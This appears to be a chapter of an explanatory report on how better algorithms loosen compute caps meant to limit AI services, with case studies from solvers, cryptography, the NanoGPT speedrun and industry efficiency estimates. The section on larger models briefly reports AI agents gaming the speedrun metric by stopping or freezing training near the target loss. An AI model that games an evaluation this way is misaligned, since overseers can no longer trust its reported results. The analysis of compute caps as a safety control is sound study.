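Published estimates of solver speed-ups vary widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a machine-independent MILP speed-up of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, or about 1.76 times a year. An earlier comparison by Andrea Lodi, cited by Koch and colleagues, found an average speed-up of only 68 times between the 1991 and 2007 versions of one leading solver. The estimates cover different periods, problems and time limits, and the people who made them may have had different interests. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*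 (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed a 21-year benchmark of LP solvers and had an incentive to show large gains, although the paper judges his method conservative in one respect.

This spread matters a great deal to anyone setting a cap, because over ten years an annual multiplier of 1.22 raises effective compute about 7-fold, while one of 1.76 raises it about 285-fold. Progress has continued since 2020, when none of the leading solvers used graphics chips. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that developers now use these chips effectively for linear programs.

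Koch and colleagues' results also confirm a point from chess, that a program's diminishing returns to compute do not limit its successor. With 24 hours instead of two, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems, so an operator who tested them might have concluded that the exact size of the budget hardly mattered. New solvers took less than ten minutes on most of the problems that the old ones could not solve in 24 hours.

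Node counts would have been an unreliable warning of progress. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 nodes in 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new solver examined one node and finished in under three seconds on the modern machine. Faster hardware can explain perhaps a factor of 20 in that speedup of nearly 44,000. The new solver had simplified and tightened the problem so well that it had nothing left to branch on, so a cap on nodes would have become many thousands of times looser. On another problem, the new solver finished 209 times sooner despite examining slightly more nodes than the old one, so a cap on nodes would not have shown the progress.

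### Problems that stopped improving

Chess and solvers attract a lot of talent and money, so they might not be typical. For a much broader sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families. A family is all the algorithms that solve one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with problem size.

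Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. These large gains typically came from replacing a method whose computation grew exponentially with problem size with one whose computation grew far more slowly. The median family improved by 6 percent a year for problems with a thousand data points and by 28 percent for problems with a billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18 percent at the smaller size and 43 percent at the larger.

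Erosion is therefore not universal, but caps in the half of families without progress may be less safe than they appear. Sherry and Thompson's measure leaves out improvements that help on practical problems without changing the worst case. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold LP speed-up in a period when, by their account, theory hardly advanced. Some of the stagnant families may also have received little research. Improvements are also large and infrequent. For an array of a million numbers, one algorithm for finding the stretch with the largest sum was a million times faster than brute force. A cap on a service that solved this problem could have looked stable at every annual review until someone published that algorithm.

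Another possible reason for a lack of progress, according to Sherry and Thompson, is that some families already have an optimal algorithm. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a certain kind can solve a problem in fewer than a given number of steps. Because it covers algorithms nobody has invented yet, it gives a much firmer guarantee than a long period without improvement.

The standard example is comparison sorting, in which a program puts a list in order by repeatedly asking which of two items comes first. A list of *n* different items can start in any of *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to tell them all apart, because each one needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. The program therefore needs

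2^*k* ≥ *n*!, or *k* ≥ log₂(*n*!)

For 1,000 items, this gives at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can need 499,500. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list and then combines them, never needs more than 8,977. In the worst case, a fixed budget of comparisons can therefore sort more than 50 times as many such lists with merge sort as with bubble sort. No further discovery can reduce merge sort's worst case by more than about 5 percent.

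Even this guarantee covers only programs that sort by comparing. If the items are whole numbers in a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the list out in order, without making any comparisons. A cap on comparisons would not restrict this program, which would also need fewer operations in total for a long list. To use a lower bound for safety, an operator has to know that the service cannot switch to a method the bound doesn't cover.

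Nobody has a comparable proof for the problems that matter most here. Computer scientists widely believe that every SAT algorithm takes exponential time on some problems, but proving even a much weaker claim would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field. Even with a worst-case bound, we would know little about the rotas and truck schedules that solvers handle every day.

### How factoring got easier

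For decades, cryptographers have measured safety margins by the number of operations an attack would take, mostly without proof that it needs that many. RSA, the cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in 1977, relies on factoring being hard. A user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the user's messages. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message that the three inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit product, later known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years.

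It took less than 17 years. Between September 1993 and April 1994, more than 600 volunteers ran a factoring program on about 1,600 machines and sent in their results over the internet. A supercomputer at Bell Labs did the last stage of the computation, and the decrypted message read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

The volunteers used a version of the quadratic sieve, a method from the 1980s. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *N*, the number to be factored, rather than testing possible divisors. For *N* = 1,649, dividing 41² leaves 32 and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the difference 114 − 80 = 34 should share a factor with 1,649. Both are multiples of 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. For large numbers, the method needs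 many remainders that, like 32 and 200, break down into small primes, and thousands of computers can collect them independently.

Algorithmic progress explains only part of the gap between 40 quadrillion years and eight months. Computers had also become much faster, and the volunteers had many of them. The 1977 estimate was also probably far too high. A table that the inventors published early in 1978 assumed one operation per microsecond and gave 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one, so their own method would have put 129 digits somewhere in between.

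Rivest allowed for both kinds of progress in LCS35, a puzzle he set in 1999. Solving it meant squaring a number about 80 trillion times, with each step depending on the one before, unless the solver could factor a 616-digit number. He chose the number of steps so that the job would take about 35 years, allowing for faster chips, and noted that a breakthrough in factoring would make the puzzle easier. Nobody found a shortcut, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. The budget was still accurate as a number of squarings, but the solution came about 15 years earlier than Rivest had estimated.

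### Smaller machines for the same key

RSA users responded to better factoring with longer keys, and 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) is now a common length. No ordinary computer is close to factoring such a number. The main threat is a quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which factors efficiently. Nobody has built a large enough machine, so researchers estimate how many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, it would need. Physical qubits make errors so often that it takes many of them to store one reliable unit of information.

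Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that the task would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025) made the same assumptions about the hardware in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* and lowered the estimate to under one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He used approximate arithmetic that needs far fewer qubits, stored idle qubits more densely, and gave less space to producing the special states that the most resource-intensive operations consume.

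The 20-fold reduction is in the number of qubits. The earlier design needed 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's unrounded figures are about 898,000 qubits and just under five days, or 107 million qubit-hours. A safety margin stated in qubits therefore shrank by a factor of more than 20, but one stated in qubit-hours shrank by only a third. The number of resource-intensive logical operations rose from about 3 billion to 6.5 billion, so anyone counting only those would have thought the attack was getting harder.

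Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same assumptions, but within a year other researchers had done so by changing the assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives an estimate of under 100,000 qubits and about a month, using error-correcting codes that require more complicated connections between qubits. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, and their main estimate requires qubits that go about 100 years without a particular type of error, far longer than anyone has achieved. They calculate that better algorithms, error correction and hardware designs have together cut the estimated product of qubits and time by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years.

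Outsiders may find it harder to follow further progress. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) cut the number of qubits needed to break another widely used cipher almost 20-fold, to under half a million. They withheld the details of the attack because they think attackers could soon use them. Instead, they published a cryptographic proof that they have circuits of the stated size, so others can check the claim without learning the method. A less conscientious group might publish nothing, and users would then go on measuring their margin against an attack that was no longer the best.

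### Why searching for an AES key stayed hard

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, encrypts data with a secret key of at least 128 bits. An attacker guessing a 128-bit key has 2^128 possibilities to try, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a quintillion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Cryptanalysts have studied AES intensively, yet the best published shortcuts against the full cipher reduce the work by a factor of only about four. That shortens an attack of 11 trillion years to just under 3 trillion. Over a comparable period, MILP solvers became 50 times faster on the problems they could already solve and became able to solve many others.

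Nobody has proved that AES has no better shortcut. There is a lower bound on the work for an idealized version of the task, in which the attacker can only test keys and learns nothing from a wrong one. An ordinary computer has to try half the keys on average. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs roughly the square root of the number of keys, and researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better. For a 128-bit key, that still means about 2^64 slow and expensive steps, which the machine has to perform largely in sequence. Babbush and colleagues consider Bitcoin's proof of work, also a brute-force search, immune to Grover's algorithm.

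Even without shortcuts, a search becomes feasible if the margin is too small. The Data Encryption Standard, AES's predecessor, had a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found such a key by brute force in under three days. Cheaper hardware had eliminated the margin without a better algorithm.

### Margins with expiry dates

Standards bodies put ciphers on a common scale called security strength. If the best known attack needs *W* operations, the strength in bits is

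*s* = log₂ *W*

AES with a 128-bit key has a nominal strength of 128 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates a 2,048-bit RSA key at only 112 bits, although the key is 16 times as long, because factoring algorithms are much faster than trying every possibility. An attack that saves a factor of 1,000 lowers the strength by about 10 bits. Bit strength resembles effective compute, since it depends on the algorithm as well as the size of the problem and has to be revised when the algorithm improves.

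NIST also sets dates for retiring keys and algorithms. It stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, although nobody had publicly factored one. Its draft plan for moving to quantum-resistant ciphers would deprecate vulnerable systems (allow but discourage them) after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Gidney does not expect a sufficiently large quantum computer by 2030, but he supports these dates because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

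The dates have to come well before the expected break because organizations take years to replace their ciphers, and an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once a better attack exists. Some security margins cannot be renewed. According to Babbush and colleagues, more than 1.7 million bitcoin are protected by an old type of lock that exposes the public key, and many of the owners have probably lost their private keys. Nobody can move coins with lost keys to a stronger cipher, so they stay under the same lock while the attacks on it improve.

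### Where AI services differ from ciphers

An operator of AI services could copy some of this practice by defining a compute cap relative to the best known algorithm and giving the cap an expiry date. The stability of AES would be much harder to copy because it is a result of deliberate design. AES mixes the key into the data so thoroughly that a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces output that looks as random as that of any other wrong key. An attacker therefore can't tell which guesses are close and refine them.

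A useful service works on problems where a partly correct answer helps find a better one. A truck schedule that is nearly right usually costs only a little more than the best one, so a solver can improve it step by step, and a developer can study good schedules to learn where the solver should search first. If a wrong schedule gave no more guidance than a wrong AES key, a scheduling service would be useless. Better algorithms exploit the same structure that makes the task worth automating.

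Cipher designers can also build in enormous margins. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES raises the number of times the scrambling step repeats from 10 to 14. Encryption then takes about 40 percent more work, while an attacker who tries every key has 2^128 times as many to try. Such a margin is possible because only the attacker has to search. A planning service, however, uses the same search to find good plans and perverse ones, so a cap strict enough to leave a huge margin against the perverse plans would also rule out most of the good ones.

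Cryptographers can define a successful attack exactly and count the operations that the best published method needs. Nobody seems to have a comparable count of how much search a planner needs to find a perverse plan, so an operator who wanted to set an expiry date for a compute cap would have to guess its initial safety margin.

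## Training a small language model on one fixed machine

Chess engines and solvers do much of their searching while they run, whereas a neural network's search happens mostly in training, when an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network performs well. Anyone who wants to limit such a system might therefore cap its training compute. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives an unusually clear record of how such a cap becomes less restrictive over time. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard on a fixed machine and compete only on how long it takes.

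*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is the code repository for a contest to train a small language model on a machine with eight H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. Contestants can change the network's design, the training method and the code, but not the training text, which comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or less.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a surprise costs a lot. Validation loss is the average over *n* tokens of text that the model did not train on:

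*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model with a loss of 3.28 assigns the right token a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8 percent, equivalent to guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. An untrained model guesses among about 50,000, which gives a loss of about 10.8. The target matches the loss of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced that model in 45 minutes on eight H100s, and his run became the first record.

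### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 |
| January 2025 | 2 min 56 s | 15 |
| October 2025 | 2 min 21 s | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31 |
| June 2026 | 77.5 s | 35 |

*Modded-NanoGPT* lists the times up to October 2025. The March 2026 time comes from METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. The June time comes from *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), in which the company Recursive reports a result by its own automated research system.

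In the first eight months the record fell 15-fold, an efficiency multiplier of about 60 a year. Jordan then changed the timing rules slightly, which put the standing record at just under three minutes. Over the next 16 months it fell to 77.5 seconds, a factor of 2.3, or about 1.9 a year. A single trend fitted to the whole contest would give 5.7 a year, far too low for the first period and far too high for the second.

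The early gains were so large because contestants were mostly catching up. Karpathy had reproduced a 2019 model, and contestants could add five years of published improvements. METR sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. A newer contest, for models that analyse tables of data, also shows that an unoptimized program can be made much faster. Contestants have already cut training on a single chip from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, according to *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*.

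If an operator sets a training cap while using an outdated program, effective compute could therefore grow 15-fold in a few months with hardly any new discoveries. Basing the cap on the best published method would at least avoid starting with that room for growth.

Progress was irregular even after the catching up. The record fell by about 1 percent between the start of February and the end of May 2025, then by 20 percent in the next three months. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it fell at a rate equivalent to a multiplier of 2.6 a year. An auditor at the end of May 2025 might reasonably have concluded that the program was close to its limit.

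In a July report, METR (2026) estimated that contestants had spent only about 1,650 hours on successful records and the failed attempts behind them, worth some $250,000 at a junior researcher's salary. Each 1 percent speed-up had cost about $200 of labour early on and about $2,500 since, and METR was surprised to find no sign of the later figure rising as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. These figures rest on two interviews and an AI model's rough estimates from the code, and they leave out the research that contestants borrowed. But they suggest that around $200,000 of labour was enough to more than double the effective compute of an already well-optimized program. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

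### Fewer operations, or the same operations in less time

Faster training always loosens a cap in seconds, but it loosens a cap in FLOP only if the model reaches the target with fewer operations. Each token that a model trains on takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the raw compute is therefore about

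*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens, so it took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. By early 2025 the record program needed only 0.73 billion tokens. If the operations per token stayed about the same, compute fell nearly 14-fold while training time fell 15-fold, so a fixed cap on FLOP would have become less restrictive by almost as much as a fixed cap on training time.

Muon, the invention among the first 20 records, was one of the changes that saved operations. It is an optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates how to change the weights. After each batch of text, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, sizes the step for each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. It averages the recent gradients into one matrix *G*, which can be split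 into a set of directions, each with its own strength. A few strong directions can dominate the step, so Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. The weights then also move in directions where the gradient is weak.

Calculating the split exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales *G* so that no strength exceeds one, then applies a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each round changes a strength *s* to

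3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

Directions with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 come out at about 0.77 and 0.71, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. Jordan reports that Muon makes training about 1.5 times as sample-efficient, so the model needs about a third less text to reach the same loss. The extra calculation adds less than 2 percent to the running time.

Low-precision arithmetic shortens training time without reducing the number of operations. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, but much of a neural network works nearly as well with 16, and some of it with 8. With fewer bits per number, the chips do more multiplications per second and move less data. Switching one set of intermediate values to 16 bits cut the record from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes in November 2024. That change would not have helped under a cap measured in FLOP.

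Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens reduces the number of operations further. Without a window, each token in an attention layer draws on information from all the tokens before it. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that makes about 2.1 million pairs, counting each token's pairing with itself. A window of 128 tokens reduces this to about 254,000. In autumn 2025 the record program began training with windows of 128 tokens in eight of its ten attention layers and 384 in the other two, then widened them as training went on. Early training therefore took fewer operations, and the model still learned to use longer passages by the end.

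Some changes to the batch and the schedule save both time and operations, while others mainly save time. The input and output layers hold a set of weights for each of the 50,000 possible tokens, and the eight chips had to exchange gradients for all of them at every step. One contestant updated these layers only every second step, which halved the traffic and saved about four seconds but left most of the arithmetic unchanged. A better schedule for the size of the steps can let the model reach the target in fewer steps, which saves operations as well as time.

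That contestant's post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, estimates the time saved by 16 changes made between July and October 2025. It attributes about 19 seconds to changes it classes as machine learning and about 9 to those it classes as engineering. A regulator could not use those labels to work out the effect on a FLOP cap. The machine-learning group includes wider use of 16-bit numbers, which saves no operations, while the engineering group includes a routine that multiplies a matrix by its transpose with half the usual arithmetic, because the result is symmetric and only half of it needs to be computed.

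Estimates for the whole period since 2019 differ on how much faster a time cap loosens than a cap on FLOP. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that both put the growth in FLOP efficiency at about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster overall, or about 2.5 times a year over seven years, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes most of the gain in time to savings in FLOP and finds other software improvements minor. The token counts from the early speedrun fit his view, but Whitfill's total would mean that an operator relying on a time cap had much less protection than one relying on a FLOP cap.

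### A fixed budget and a better score

Unlike the speedrun, which shrinks the budget needed to reach a fixed standard, a safety cap holds the budget fixed while performance rises. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, also fixed the budget. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s, and the finished model and its code had to fit in a 16-megabyte file. OpenAI scored entries in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower scores are better.

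OpenAI's starting entry scored 1.2244 after ten minutes of training. Training it for four hours, 24 times as long, improved the score by 0.017, to 1.2074. A new record normally had to improve on the last by about 0.007, so three records would improve the ten-minute score by about 0.021, more than the longer training did. As with old chess engines and solvers, later programs did not share the starting program's poor returns to compute.

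The 16-megabyte file limit explains part of those poor returns. Before compression, the four-hour model scored 1.1749 and the ten-minute model 1.2172, a gap of 0.042. Rounding the weights to fit the limit removed more than half of that gap. A size cap can therefore make extra training less useful, although better compression would make the cap less restrictive.

Recursive entered a smaller contest of the same kind, in which a program has five minutes to train a model on one chip. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had already worked on the problem, and their best program scored 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's system lowered this to 0.9109. Its program also needed about 1.3 times less training time than the community's to match an earlier score of Karpathy's. The time ratio is convenient for calculating effective compute, but neither number measures what the improved model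 can do that the old one could not, and a safety case would need that information.

### Agents that improve training

In Drexler's model, development services improve other services, and AI agents have begun to do this kind of work on training programs. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce speedrun records that people had set, in some cases with hints. A year later, Recursive's system cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

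The AI company Prime Intellect had tried two coding agents on a related contest, the speedrun's optimizer track, in May 2026. Contestants in this track try to reach the target in the fewest training steps, with no limit on time. The model and the text stay fixed, and contestants can change little besides the optimizer, the schedule and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

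That is a 2 percent improvement, and the agents had a lot of help. They drew on methods others had published in the contest's repository, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The run with the fewest steps also may not use the fewest FLOP, because an optimizer can save steps by doing more arithmetic in each one.

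METR's tests on the main speedrun gave similarly modest results. It started six agents from the 85.56-second record, with up to $10,000 each for AI use and computing. After METR reran the solutions many times to filter out luck, the two best agents showed gains of about 1.5 and 1 percent, and two older ones showed none. METR estimated that people could have made the same gains for less than $4,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the best agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

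A follow-up in August suggests that the agents were improving quickly. Bakouch and Prime Intellect (2026), in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, ran 18 models on the optimizer track without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then a person had claimed a record of 2,600. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the baseline to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to that record. GPT-5.5, which had powered Codex in May with access to other people's work, closed only 8 percent. No agent found a fundamentally new method. The better ones ran more careful experiments, retested ideas that had failed earlier, and removed parts that no longer helped.

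The lack of originality is little reassurance to an operator, because most of the speedrun's progress also came from copying and adapting known ideas. If agents can do that routinely, an outdated training program may not stay outdated for long, and the slack in a carelessly set compute cap could disappear in days.

### What carries over to larger models

The speedrun model is tiny, and Jordan expects some of the contest's methods to fail at larger sizes. Others have carried over fairly well. In October 2024, when the record was about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's run, Jordan scaled the program up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the full-size GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The following January, Jordan applied the contest's code to a model with 350 million parameters and cut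 its training time from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold for the smaller model at that point. Muon has spread much further, and METR notes its use in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. Even so, a contest on small models can't show how much of the progress at leading companies depends on scale.

Two years of optimizing for one number also encourages changes that improve only that number. One of METR's agents stopped training at the first check that reached the target loss, and another froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer rejected both changes. Even on the official list, two records from May 2025, and probably the ones just before and after them, reached an average loss of 3.281 instead of 3.28. Jordan let them stand because he thought one of his own edits had caused the miss. Equal loss also doesn't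 guarantee equal ability, and the speedrun doesn't test what else its models can do.

Karpathy made a broader comparison, using the full-size GPT-2 and a score that combines 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

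Much of that fall comes from hardware. The 2019 run used 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and Karpathy's used about 24 at $3. According to the manufacturers' specifications, an H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as a TPU v3. After adjusting for the lower price and faster chips, a factor of about 28 remains, or 1.6 a year, close to the estimates of FLOP efficiency that METR cites. The match is partly luck, because the factor of 28 also includes any change in how fully the programs used their chips. It also includes the effect of better training text, which *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's account of the project, lists among the sources of the gain. On these rough figures, a training cap set in dollars in 2019 would have loosened about 600-fold by 2026, and one set in FLOP about 28-fold.

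## How fast training efficiency grows across the industry

For language models the size of GPT-2, better methods have cut the operations needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Published estimates for language models in general range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Suppose a rule limits a developer to 10^24 FLOP, and another company has just reached a dangerous capability with 100 times as much compute. The limited developer can match that capability in a little over four years if efficiency triples every year, or in less than 14 months if it grows 60-fold every year.

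Much of this spread exists because the researchers define equal performance differently and disagree about whether to include small models that learned from larger ones.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The low end of the range comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They gathered results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 and measured performance by loss on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and news text. They had complete enough records for 231 models.

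They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the law is

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers fit to data. A larger model shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third.

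Ho and colleagues then added the date. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more, at a steady rate. A model that appears *t* years after some reference year then performs like a larger model from the reference year, trained on more text:

*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*gt*) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*ht*)

Raw compute in training is about *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, as for the speedrun models. A developer using the methods of the reference year would have had to pay for the larger model and the longer text, which gives the effective compute:

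*E* = 6 × *N*_eff × *D*_eff = *C* × e^((*g* + *h*)*t*)

This is the earlier formula *E* = *R* × *m*^*t*, with an efficiency multiplier *m* of e^(*g* + *h*). Because the two growth rates add, effective compute would double every 8.5 months if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months. In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, it doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a multiplier of about 2.7 a year, which other writers usually round to 3.

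The fit has a serious weakness because newer models had both better methods and far more compute, and a statistical model can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Anson Ho, the lead author, discusses a related problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His fit treated all developers in a given year as equally good, though some had better methods than others. If those developers also tended to use more compute, or less, the estimate is off. Parker Whitfill, an economist who raised this objection, thinks the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the rebuttal potentially "quite a devastating" one, and with updated data he now gives the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year.

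The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Many of the capabilities that might matter for a safety rule come from post-training, and loss on Wikipedia articles predicts them poorly.

### From loss to benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what a model can do. But most of them are useful for only a year or two, since every model fails a new benchmark and before long every model passes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess ratings let us compare players who have never met. They then related a model's capability *S* to its training compute *F*:

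*S* = *k* × ln *F* + *q*

Here *k* is the capability gained from extra compute, and *q* is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating *k* required families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168.

Among the most capable models of each period, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore let *k* × ln *F* fall by 0.297, which means dividing the compute by

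e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year. The range is wide because *k* sits inside an exponential. Llama 2's *k* of 0.20 gives a central estimate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1's *k* of 0.12 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the highest *q* at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9.

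In the same data, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. With training compute fixed, better methods and data alone would have raised it by an estimated 0.3 units a year. On these central estimates, a cap on training compute would have removed a little under half of the growth, though the fixed-compute figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

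Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, meaning small models trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. They wanted to know what a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and a distilled model's training run does not include the compute used for its teacher. Developers often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have stayed in the data.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

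The highest estimates deliberately include distilled models because they measure catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach an existing capability. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is usually easier because a later developer knows the capability is attainable, may know how others reached it, and can train on the output of a model that already has it.

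Aaron Scher measured catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. He took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and set a threshold at every five points. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.

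| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median is 16-fold. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, giving no weight to the top three thresholds, and got 57, which he rounds to 60. But without the threshold of 45, the same weights give about 25.

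The 45-point line shows how the method can go wrong. The first model to score 45 was Grok 3, which xAI trained with a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, and as Scher says, nobody improved algorithms that much in a week. The line also covers less than seven months, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any error. Even without Grok 3, the line falls by more than three orders of magnitude a year. The method also tends to favor models whose compute has been underestimated, because it selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each threshold.

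Rohin Shah, who summarized Drexler's model and co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, was Scher's main critic. He thought the rate for catching up with inefficient models such as Grok 3 should be separate from the rate for catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He first suspected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and one large Llama model, but he withdrew that claim after Scher removed both and the average fell only to 44 while the median stayed at 16. He still expects the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and newer models do more of their computing at inference, when they answer. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

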